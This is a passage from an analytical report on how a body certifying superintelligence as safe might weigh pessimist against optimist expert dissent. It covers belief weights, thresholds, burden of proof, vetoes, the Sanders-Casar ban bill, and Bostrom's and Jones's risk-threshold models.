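# Unequal weight for pessimist and optimist expert dissent in certifying superintelligence as safe

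## The proposed safety condition and the experts who might dissent from it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies say they aim to build it. Some prominent researchers, and some leaders of those companies, think it could lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. One response is to forbid superintelligence until experts broadly agree that its developers will build it safely.

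A rule like that has to deal with two kinds of dissenting experts. Some will warn that a system is dangerous although most of their colleagues think it safe. Others will complain that their colleagues are holding back a safe system or attaching pointless conditions to it. Whether the warnings should count for more than the complaints depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, how much each kind of dissent reveals about the danger, and who has to prove what. It also depends on what "count for more" means, since the phrase covers several quite different rules.

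### The condition and its gaps

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, published the best-known wording of the safety condition in its October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence to stay in place until two conditions hold. One is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the other is "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed. The early signatories listed in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. In the release, Russell described the proposal as a requirement for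 adequate safety measures and denied that it was a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense.

The consensus has to be that superintelligence *will* be built safely, which depends on the builders' conduct as well as the soundness of their method. A scientist might accept that a careful team could build a safe superintelligence and still doubt that the team at hand is careful. The prohibition also may not end before the two conditions hold, but the Statement does not require a government to end it once they do.

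The proposed prohibition also doesn't specify who would judge that a consensus exists. It could be a scientific academy, a regulator, an international panel or a survey firm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned about extinction from AI, sketches such a prohibition as a treaty. The treaty would give the decisions to an Executive Council with the United States and China as its initial members, on the grounds that any AI agreement depends on those two governments and that a small council can change the rules quickly. The council would still have to choose which scientists to ask and find out what they think.

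The word "broad" is just as open to interpretation. It might mean two thirds of experts or nine tenths, and the experts might be everyone who publishes on machine learning or only the much smaller group who study how to control AI. On most readings, the field is currently far from meeting the condition. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans on all tasks. But the survey is three years old and covered such AI in general. A panel reviewing test results from one particular system might divide quite differently.

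The text also doesn't mention dissent. "Broad" presumably falls short of unanimous, so a consensus could survive a few dissenters, but how many and of which kind is left open. The condition is still asymmetric, because lifting the prohibition takes wide agreement and keeping it takes none. An even split among experts leaves the prohibition in place, which is why the complaint that the condition gives pessimists a veto has force.

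How much these gaps matter depends on what the Statement is for. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, explains in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he signed it to make widespread opposition visible, with detailed policy to come later. He also doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and thinks the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. His post includes an exchange in which Dean Ball, a critic of the Statement, said that "until proven safe" troubled him more than a flat "never" would have, because he could not see how existing research would proceed under such a condition. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that reformers rightly called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

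Tegmark's reply is a fair defence of a petition, which only has to state a general aim. It is little help to a body that must rule on an actual system, because that body must first decide whose opinions to collect and what to do when they conflict.

### A ban that experts could not lift

A bill now before the US Congress drops the expert condition. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026, and the release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, said it would "permanently ban" the development and deployment of superintelligent AI. Sanders and Casar's short summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not use the word "permanently", but it gives no condition for lifting the ban. The sponsors had not released the full text on the day of the announcement, as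 Axios noted in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), but they introduced the bill on 23 September and the text is now public as Senate bill 5493. It has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

The bill combines the ban with a temporary pause on less powerful "advanced" AI, meaning systems whose training takes 10^25 or more computing operations. As Stan (2026) explained in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and had set clear rules, and companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public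 deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This approval process would apply only to systems below the level of superintelligence.

The sponsors' summary describes an Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board of experts, which would give the department independent scientific and technical advice. The summary includes no rule for disagreement among the board's members. Their disagreement could not lead to approval of superintelligence, since Congress would already have banned it. They could still disagree about whether a given system falls under the ban, because the definitions leave plenty of room for interpretation. The Statement concerns AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar's proposal would cover any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or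 that someone could easily modify to do so, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

The bill would also outlaw systems with any of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have described today's models as able to automate research to build smarter AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) concluded that, on the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies have already built. That reading relies on the wording of a press release, which a regulator might not follow. But it is a real example of the complaint that a safety rule is too strict, and board members could easily have the same dispute over each new model.

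Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, objected to the proposal on the day it was announced. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepted that the country needs an AI agency and may need a pause lasting years. He opposed a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI, which he considered too broad and certain to leave the United States behind. He preferred a formula from Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Under it, companies could develop more capable and autonomous systems only if they "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they have sufficient alignment, control and oversight. He argued partly that a high but achievable standard gives companies something to work towards, while only an act of Congress could undo a permanent ban.

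In this report, *certification* means a formal finding by an expert body that a particular superintelligent system or project is safe enough to go ahead, which is close to Aguirre's formula. No body yet certifies superintelligence, and the nearest proposals stop short of certification. Under another US bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act of Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, the Department of Energy would evaluate whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and would recommend oversight measures, according to the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. This work would inform Congress. Dissent from a certifying body's findings is therefore still hypothetical, and the current disagreement is over what the rule should be.

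### Four outcomes and two kinds of dissent

Suppose such a body existed and a developer brought it a system. The body can certify the system or refuse, and the system is either safe or unsafe regardless of what the body believes, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The system is in fact safe | The system is in fact unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **The body certifies** | A safe system goes ahead | Wrongful permission |
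| **The body refuses** | Wrongful prohibition | A dangerous system stays off |

*Wrongful permission* means certifying an unsafe system, and *wrongful prohibition* means refusing a safe one. The body cannot observe directly whether a system is safe. It can at best use test results, arguments and its experts' opinions to estimate the probability that the system would cause a catastrophe. Unless the evidence improves, any policy that makes one error rarer will tend to make the other more common. At the extremes, the body could eliminate wrongful permission by refusing every system, or wrongful prohibition by certifying every system.

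In practice, the body has more options than the table shows. It might certify a system with conditions, such as outside monitoring or a limit on what the system may control. A condition that adds nothing to safety is a milder form of wrongful prohibition, because it gives up some of the benefit of a safe system.

*Pessimist dissent* is an expert's objection that a system the body would certify is dangerous. Listening to a pessimist who is right prevents a wrongful permission, while listening to one who is mistaken produces a wrongful prohibition. *Optimist dissent* is an expert's objection that a refusal, or a condition attached to a certificate, is needlessly strict. Listening to an optimist can prevent a wrongful prohibition if the optimist is right, or lead to a wrongful permission if not. A certificate with heavy conditions may draw both kinds of dissent, from an expert who thinks no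 conditions would make the system safe and from another who thinks it needed none.

The labels "pessimist" and "optimist" describe the direction of an objection, not the temperament of the person making it. Marcus is not enthusiastic about the AI industry, but his objection to the Sanders-Casar ban is an optimist one because he says the rule is too strict.

Experts who dissent in the same direction may object for different reasons. Cappelletti quoted two pessimists who support the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, made a claim about probability, saying that an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, put no figure on the danger but objected to the gamble itself. He said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".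 Optimists can also differ, since one expert may think that catastrophe is very unlikely, while another accepts the body's estimate of the danger but thinks that delay would sacrifice too much.

Two experts could both put the danger at 2% and still dissent in opposite directions, one because they consider that risk far too high to accept and the other because they consider it low enough. Giving one expert's probability more weight would not settle their disagreement, because both gave the same probability.

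### What "more weight" can mean

Someone who says that pessimists deserve more weight may have any of four rules in mind.

*Belief weight* is how far an expert's opinion moves the body's estimate of the danger. Giving pessimists more of it means treating their opinions as better evidence, so the estimate itself rises when they object. This has to be justified by a difference in knowledge or reliability. For example, the pessimists may have noticed something their colleagues missed, or experts in their position may raise false alarms less often than optimists give false reassurance. Without a reason of this kind, the extra weight only makes the estimate less accurate.

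The *decision threshold* is the highest probability of catastrophe at which the body will still certify. Lowering it doesn't change the body's estimate of that probability. How low to set it depends on how much worse it is to certify an unsafe system than to refuse a safe one. A body with a very low threshold can give every expert's opinion equal weight and still refuse most of the time. Pessimists will then get their way more often because the body tolerates less risk, not because it considers them better informed.

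The *burden of proof* determines which side loses if the evidence is not good enough. Weak evidence therefore leads to refusal if the developer carries the burden, and to certification if the objectors do. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be for the side carrying the burden to win. Aguirre's formula sets both by requiring developers to make the demonstration "with high assurance". This works differently from lowering the risk threshold. Suppose the body's experts put the danger of each of two systems at 2%, but one estimate rests on years of testing and the other on little more than a guess. A 5% threshold alone would let both through, whereas a body that puts the burden on the developer could certify the well-tested system and refuse the other.

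A *veto* is the power of one person or a minority to block a certificate whatever the others think. It requires no estimate or threshold. Unlike the other three rules, it leaves the body no room to conclude that a pessimist is mistaken and go ahead.

An argument for one of these rules does not necessarily support the others. Someone might think that the pessimists on a panel are no better informed than anyone else, and so deserve no extra belief weight, but still want a very low threshold. Another person might want the developer to carry a heavy burden but firmly oppose letting any individual block the result.

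### A panel of nine

An invented example shows how the rules differ. Nine experts assess a system. Six put the probability of catastrophe at 0.5%, two pessimists put it at 20%, and one optimist puts it at 0.01%. The body averages the nine figures and certifies the system if the average is below 5%.

With equal weights, the nine figures total 43.01 percentage points and average 4.8%, so the body certifies. If each pessimist counts three times, the total rises to 123.01 across 13 votes, the average becomes 9.5%, and the body refuses. It also refuses if it gives the pessimists no extra weight but ignores the optimist, because 43 divided by eight is 5.4%. Two other rules block the certificate even when all the weights are equal.

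| Rule | Average | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all nine equally | 4.8% | 5% | Certify |
| Count each pessimist three times | 9.5% | 5% | Refuse |
| Ignore the optimist | 5.4% | 5% | Refuse |
| Count all nine equally, with a stricter threshold | 4.8% | 1% | Refuse |
| Count all nine equally, and let any pessimist veto | 4.8% | 5% | Refuse |

Four rules produce the same refusal, so an observer who saw only the verdict could not tell which one the body had used. But the body would owe the developer a different explanation under each. If it counted the pessimists three times, it should be able to say why their judgment is more reliable. If it used the 1% threshold, it has to justify that number. The table leaves out the burden of proof because the nine numbers do not show how good the evidence behind them is. A body that put the burden on the developer might find that an average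 of 4.8% rested mostly on guesswork, and refuse.

The example is deliberately close to the threshold, and the pessimists need far less than triple weight to bring the average up to 5%. A weight of about 1.07 each would be enough.

Equal weights do not give the experts equal influence, either. Each pessimist's 20% adds 2.2 percentage points to the average. The optimist's great confidence has almost no effect, since the average would still round to 4.8% if that expert had said 0.5% like the six in the middle. Ignoring the optimist reverses the result only because it removes one low number from the pool, and ignoring any one of the six would reverse it too. A plain average of probabilities therefore leans towards people who report high figures, even when they get no extra weight.

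The two verdicts also draw unequal dissent. If the body certifies, the two pessimists object. If it refuses, the optimist is likely to object, and the six in the middle may well join in, since each of them puts the danger at 0.5%, below both the 5% and 1% thresholds, so optimist dissent can come from a large majority of a panel.

The 5% threshold is only an example, and many people who worry about superintelligence would find it far too high. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and point out that societies routinely take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry.

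Averaging is also an illustration, and nobody has shown that a certifying body ought to combine opinions this way. If the panel took the median, the middle of the nine estimates, the result would be 0.5%, and counting the pessimists three times would not change it. If it averaged the odds on a logarithmic scale, which gives very small probabilities much more influence, the result would be about 0.8%. Both methods use the same nine experts with equal weights, and either result would meet even the 1% threshold.

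## Comparing the cost of wrongly permitting with the cost of wrongly forbidding

The nine experts' average of 4.8% led to a certificate under a 5% threshold and a refusal under a 1% threshold, but nothing in the example justified either threshold. The right threshold depends on how the harm of wrongly permitting a superintelligence compares with the harm of wrongly forbidding it, and it can be calculated from that comparison with a short formula.

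### The threshold formula

Let *p* be the probability that the system is unsafe. Let *P* be the loss from wrongly permitting a system, meaning how much worse it is to certify an unsafe system than to refuse it. Let *F* be the loss from wrongly forbidding one, meaning how much worse it is to refuse a safe system than to certify it.

If the body certifies, it makes a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected loss is *p* × *P*. If it refuses, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Certifying has the lower expected loss when *p* × *P* is less than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

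*p* < *F* / (*F* + *P*)

Only the ratio between the two losses matters.

| Wrongful permission compared with wrongful prohibition | Certify only if the danger is below |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% |
| 19 times as bad | 5% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% |
| 999 times as bad | 0.1% |

In choosing between 5% and 1%, the panel was therefore choosing whether to treat wrongly permitting as 19 or 99 times worse than wrongly forbidding. At the panel's average of 4.8%, the verdict changes at a ratio of about 20. Expertise in machine learning doesn't help much in choosing that ratio, since it depends on how much the benefits and dangers matter to people.

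The formula also does not automatically favor caution. If wrongly forbidding a system were the worse mistake, the threshold would rise above 50%, and the body would certify systems it thought were probably unsafe.

Legal theorists have applied the same reasoning to criminal trials. Ligertwood, in *The Uncertainty of Proof* (1976), sets out the legal scholar John Kaplan's 1968 formula, in which a jury weighs the harm of convicting an innocent person against the harm of acquitting a guilty one. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad, the jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, anything over 50% is enough. A certifying body that considered wrongful permission ten times as bad as wrongful prohibition would likewise need to be about 91% sure that a system was safe.

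Ligertwood objected that criminal courts don't work this way, and gave the example of a man on trial for burglary after a spate of break-ins. Acquitting him could do great harm if he committed them all, while a jury might see little harm in convicting an unemployed man with a bad record and no family to support. Kaplan's formula would then allow a conviction on slight evidence. The law instead sets the standard of proof for criminal cases in advance, whatever the consequences of a particular verdict. Australian civil courts have been more flexible. In a 1938 divorce case, *Briginshaw v. Briginshaw*, Justice Dixon held that the gravity of the consequences should affect whether a court is satisfied that something happened.

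A certifying body would also have to choose between a fixed threshold and one set case by case. If it recalculated *F* for every application, a developer who promised to cure cancer would get a laxer safety threshold than one who promised better office software, and every developer would have a reason to exaggerate. A fixed threshold removes that incentive but ignores real differences between systems. The fairness objection applies less well to certification. A fixed criminal standard protects the accused from being sacrificed for everyone else's benefit, whereas a laxer certification standard would mostly put the public's lives at risk.

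### How the ratio depends on who counts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made two arguments, more than twenty years apart, that put the ratio of these two harms at opposite extremes. In 2003 he considered delays to technological progress in general, as a utilitarian who counts every future life equally would see them. Galaxies last for billions of years, and a surviving humanity could fill that time with enormous numbers of people. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so he concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

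Suppose ten more years of work would make a superintelligent system safe, and launching it while still unsafe would forfeit a billion years. The threshold is then ten in a billion, or one in a hundred million. No foreseeable test could show that a system was that safe, so on this view the body should keep waiting as long as waiting helps at all.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only the people now alive. It compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die too. The average person has roughly 40 years left. If a safe superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400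 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97.1%.

The same threshold formula applies here with different inputs. If an unsafe system is launched, each person loses the 40 years they would otherwise have had, so *P* is 40. If a safe one is never launched, each person loses the other 1,360 years, so *F* is 1,360. The threshold is therefore 1,360 divided by 1,400, or 97.1%. Wrongly forbidding is now 34 times as bad as wrongly permitting, so the formula favours the optimists.

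The threshold is lower if the medical benefits are smaller. With a gain of only 20 years, *F* is 20 and the threshold is 20/60, or 33.3%. Bostrom also considers that life might become better as well as longer. If each year after a successful launch were worth two of today's, the threshold would rise to 98.6% for the long life and 66.7% for the 20-year gain.

The AI system is the same at both thresholds, one in a hundred million and 97%. Much of the gap between them comes from whether future generations count. The two calculations also differ in what refusal means, which is a ten-year delay to superintelligence in the first and a permanent ban in the second.

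### Faster growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones reached much more moderate thresholds by looking at living standards. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when a society should accept a risk of extinction in return for much faster economic growth. In the 2023 working-paper version, he first supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, compared with the historical US rate of about 2%, and that each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. He says he made up the risk figure.

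The comparison depends heavily on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number often called the curvature of utility. At a curvature of 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing however rich they already are. At 2 or more, the benefit shrinks so quickly that even infinite consumption would add only a limited amount.

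In the United States today, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to extra consumption, so risking lives for growth makes less sense. With 10% annual growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, society should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. At a curvature of 1, that takes 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated risk of extinction is 33%. At a curvature of 2, it takes four and a half years, for a 57% rise in consumption and a 4% risk. At 3, the accepted risk is only 2%. If the annual risk were 2%, society should not use the AI at all under any of these curvatures.

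His second model is closer to a certification decision because the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the technology. It gives the highest risk worth accepting under different assumptions about the benefits.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption immediately | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

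These cutoffs also follow the threshold formula, with the value of life without AI as *P* and the extra value that AI would add as *F*. A cutoff of 4.9% means that wrongly permitting is about 19 times as bad as wrongly forbidding, and a cutoff of 1.9% means it is about 52 times as bad. So fairly ordinary economic assumptions can justify a low threshold without assuming a future that lasts billions of years. Jones finds the results at a curvature of 1 unappealing because they would justify almost any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise prefers a value above 1, at which even extremely high consumption adds only a finite amount of wellbeing.

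The last column assumes that AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. Longer lives don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, so the acceptable risk rises to between a quarter and a third even at the higher curvatures. Bostrom's threshold is so high for the same reason, since nearly all of the benefit in his calculation is extra life. An optimist who relies on a high threshold therefore needs to argue that a safe superintelligence would make people live much longer, not just make them richer.

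Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and a curvature of 2, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't increase life expectancy. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because many future people would also live longer.

### Objections to the 97% figure

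Bostrom's paper drew strong objections, partly because he was known for warning about extinction. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström complained that it leaves out future generations, whom he and many other people care about. The paper does discuss people's concern for others, but only for others who are alive now. Häggström also doubted that ordinary people would take anything like the gamble the calculation favours. He guessed, without citing a survey, that most would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000.

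His other main complaint was about consent. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom doesn't discuss the matter. This objection would stand even if the calculation were correct, just as a surgeon who is right that an operation would extend a patient's life still needs the patient's consent.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people want things a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that people also care about their parents, who have less time to wait. He said he was examining one element of a more plausible overall view, and that analysing a patient's options does not take the decision away from the patient.

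Another commenter pointed out that every earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to stake humanity's survival on a slim chance of very long life. Some readers defended Bostrom's focus on the living. One cited survey research by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked the question in its simplest form did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad.

Another objection is that the arithmetic treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to a scheme that certainly kills 97% of people, chosen at random, and lets the rest live for 1,400 years, because each person faces the same risk either way. Most people would find the second scheme monstrous, and it at least leaves survivors who could have descendants. Jones's models also treat the two risks as equivalent, but he notes that many people don't, and that taking their view into account could lead to lower thresholds.

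Bostrom answered that, given its assumptions, the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at a risk of up to 97%. He said he never meant it to show that such a risk is acceptable. He also suggested that deliberately killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even when the numbers match. The paper says that its analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

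Häggström expected this defence and called it a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He has a point about the presentation, since the paper states the surgery analogy without limiting it to people who care only about those now alive. But Bostrom is right about what the calculation can show, and it does not justify a certifying body using 97% as its threshold. The calculation still matters to anyone who gives some weight to living people's interests, because it shows that they could lose a great deal if a safe system were refused.

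### When the body can look again

The 97% figure depends on a choice between launching now and never launching. A certifying body rarely faces that choice, because it can review a rejected system again the next year, after more tests and repairs, whereas it cannot revisit an approval that has led to extinction. The loss from wrongly forbidding a system is therefore usually limited to the harm of waiting until the next review, which is much smaller than the whole value of superintelligence. Precautionary principles often draw on this difference in reversibility. In economics, Jones cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that delaying the adoption of a powerful technology can be best when its harms are partly irreversible.

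Bostrom's own figures show how much difference a review can make. His basic model assumes that about one person in 40 dies each year, so delaying a safe system for a year shortens the average person's expected life by about 34 years. If a year of further work would make an unsafe system safe, the body should certify immediately only when the danger is below 2.4%. If the year would only reveal whether the system was safe, and the developer would have to abandon an unsafe one for good, the threshold rises to about 46%, because refusing an unsafe system saves only the 40 years people would expect to live without superintelligence. Both thresholds are far below 97%.

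The model probably also overstates the harm of a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. The model's annual rate is 2.5% because it spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people now alive will die decades from now. At the actual death rate, the average person loses about 10 years of expected life from a year's delay, and the two thresholds fall to roughly 0.7% and 20%.

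Bostrom also calculates the launch date that gives people now alive the most expected years of life, assuming that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mostly give short delays. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months when it starts at 20% and 9.4 years when it starts at 50%. If research makes no progress, it is best to launch immediately at any risk below 97.1%.

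The same equations give the level of danger below which launching is better than waiting longer. The right-hand column adds a 3% discount rate, so a year of life counts for about 3% less for each year it lies in the future.

| Yearly reduction in the danger | Launch once the danger is below (no discounting) | Launch once the danger is below (3% discounting) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 44.2% |
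| 1% | 69.3% | 37.3% |
| 10% | 18.6% | 15.1% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Discounting matters most when progress is slow. It shrinks the value of centuries of extra life, most of which lie far in the future, while the risk of dying soon counts almost in full. For a danger that starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting raises Bostrom's best delay from zero to 29 years. But if life after a successful launch would also be much better than life today, discounting can shorten the best delay, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

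When safety research is productive, even someone who counts only people now alive ends up with a threshold between about 1% and 3%, close to that of someone who regards wrongful permission as 30 to 100 times worse than wrongful prohibition. Much of the apparent conflict over values disappears. The remaining disagreement is about how much safer another year of work would make the system, which experts in AI safety can help estimate.

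Nobody knows how productive safety research would be. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this uncertainty using judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measurements. In its main scenario, developing AI at full speed for 18 months, until it dominates top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks, carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a company instead put all its computing power into safety research first and then resumed development, the chance would fall to 8%. This holds even if the research is barely productive enough to keep the monthly risk under a fixed ceiling without delaying progress by more than a year. Customers would lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI services over five years. With less productive research, meeting the same ceiling could take years.

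Bostrom expects waiting to be most productive just after a superintelligent system exists, because researchers can then study it and use its abilities to help. He tried eight scenarios with a burst of rapid progress at that point. With an initial danger of 20%, the best pause was between about 4 and 16 months in seven scenarios and zero in the other. A certifying body would have a finished system to assess at roughly the same point, so the argument for refusing at first and reviewing soon is stronger then than earlier in development.

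Reviews can help the optimists as well. In another of Bostrom's models, nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is, and periodic tests give imperfect evidence. Tests improved the expected outcome in all eight scenarios. In one, they lengthened the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and reduced the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shortened the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, while the average risk at launch rose slightly. A ban that nobody may reconsider loses this benefit because it stays in place however good the test results are.

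Besides choosing whether to launch or wait, a society can spend more on making the wait productive. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) found that most of the assumptions he tried would justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing that risk, even if society placed no value on future generations. Houlden, in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended Jones's earlier model to allow pauses. After Houlden corrected a mistake in the code in August 2025, the model favoured at least some pause in certain cases.

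### Refusals that do lasting harm

The argument from reviews depends on someone reconsidering the refusal. Bostrom lists ways a pause could do lasting damage. A temporary moratorium might harden into a permanent ban. Enforcement might need a powerful control apparatus that pushes society towards totalitarian rule. Development might continue in secret, or in the least cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms might improve in the meantime and cause a sudden, more dangerous leap when the pause ends. He does not say how likely each of these is.

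The danger of a permanent ban matters even to someone who thinks delay does almost no harm. Suppose that a refusal has a 2% chance of becoming permanent, and that a world without superintelligence would lose everything that makes the long-term future valuable. Refusing a safe system then forfeits 2% of that value on average. Refusing an unsafe system preserves the other 98%, assuming that developers eventually build a safe one. The ratio of *P* to *F* is 98 to 2, so the threshold is 2%. On these assumptions, the threshold always equals the probability that the refusal becomes permanent.

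So the far future does not automatically justify a threshold of one in a hundred million. An optimist can accept that extinction would be an incalculable loss and still object that refusing permission might lose the same future. The pessimist's best reply is that humanity could flourish without superintelligence. If a permanent ban would lose only half of the future's value, the threshold in the example falls from 2% to 1%. If it would lose very little, the optimist's objection has hardly any force.

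How likely a refusal is to become permanent depends partly on its form. A pause by one leading company alone will tend to end when a competitor catches up. Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced global prohibition is the most likely to become permanent, because it would leave nowhere for development to continue. A delay can also be extended repeatedly, since each generation of leaders may be healthy enough to want to wait a few more decades. The Sanders-Casar bill would be hard to undo because it gives no condition for lifting its ban. A certifying body's refusals would be less likely to become permanent if it had to reconsider a system whenever a developer brought new evidence.

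Waiting also leaves people exposed to other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war, which a safe superintelligence might help prevent. If those dangers carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence would remove them, then each year of delay would add about 0.1 percentage points to the threshold, or roughly one point over ten years. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, by Binder (2021), weighs this background danger against the danger of launching. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, though he called any such estimate very speculative. Some of the background danger also comes from AI, because, as Gan points out, models already in use remain dangerous during a pause in development.

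A refusal might also fail to prevent the catastrophe because someone else builds the system. If there were a 50% chance that a rival would launch an equally dangerous system anyway, refusing would avert only half as much harm. A ratio of 99 to 1 would become 49.5 to 1, and the threshold would rise from 1% to about 2%. That change matters, but it still leaves room for a great deal of caution. Critics of a moratorium at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, went further and warned that if the United States stopped alone, it would give China an enormous advantage.

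Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, tested the idea that self-interest forces countries to keep racing. In their model, two rival states can each race, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. If the harm from losing control is small compared with the advantage of winning, both race. If the harm is large enough, each does better to pause, whatever the other does. In some cases in between, both would prefer a joint pause, but each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. Roussel and colleagues concede that the conditions for a moratorium currently look limited, although they think growing concern about AI is widening them. A certifying body's refusal is therefore worth more if a similar rule binds other countries.

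Monopoly and tyranny are harder to weigh, because either certification or a ban could produce them. A company or government with the only approved superintelligence might gain overwhelming power, and a national security exemption from a ban could give the military the same power. The comparison should therefore include only the difference between the two risks. An optimist who fears the police powers needed to enforce a ban has to show that they are more dangerous than the power a certificate would give whoever controls the system. Unlike extinction, tyranny can end, as many past tyrannies did, but a government that kept advanced AI for itself while stopping everyone else from building it might be much harder to remove.

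## Whether high stakes should change beliefs or only decisions

A certifying body should decide how much danger to tolerate by comparing the harm of approving an unsafe system with the harm of delaying a safe one. Perhaps that comparison should also affect how much it believes each expert. If a catastrophe would be far worse than a delay, then besides setting a strict threshold for approval, the body might need to give the two pessimists on the panel of nine extra weight when it estimates the danger.

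High stakes seem to be a reason to change decisions but not beliefs, because a warning doesn't become more likely to be true when the thing it warns of would be terrible. But some philosophers argue that scientists can't keep the consequences of error from influencing their findings, and one has proposed that precaution should guide what regulators believe. If they are right, the certifying body cannot simply collect neutral probabilities from its experts and apply the threshold afterwards.

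### How sure a scientist needs to be

The classic argument comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Rudner set aside the more familiar ways in which values affect science, such as the choice of which problems to study, because his opponents could reply that those choices come before the science starts. His own argument was about the scientific method itself:

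1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.

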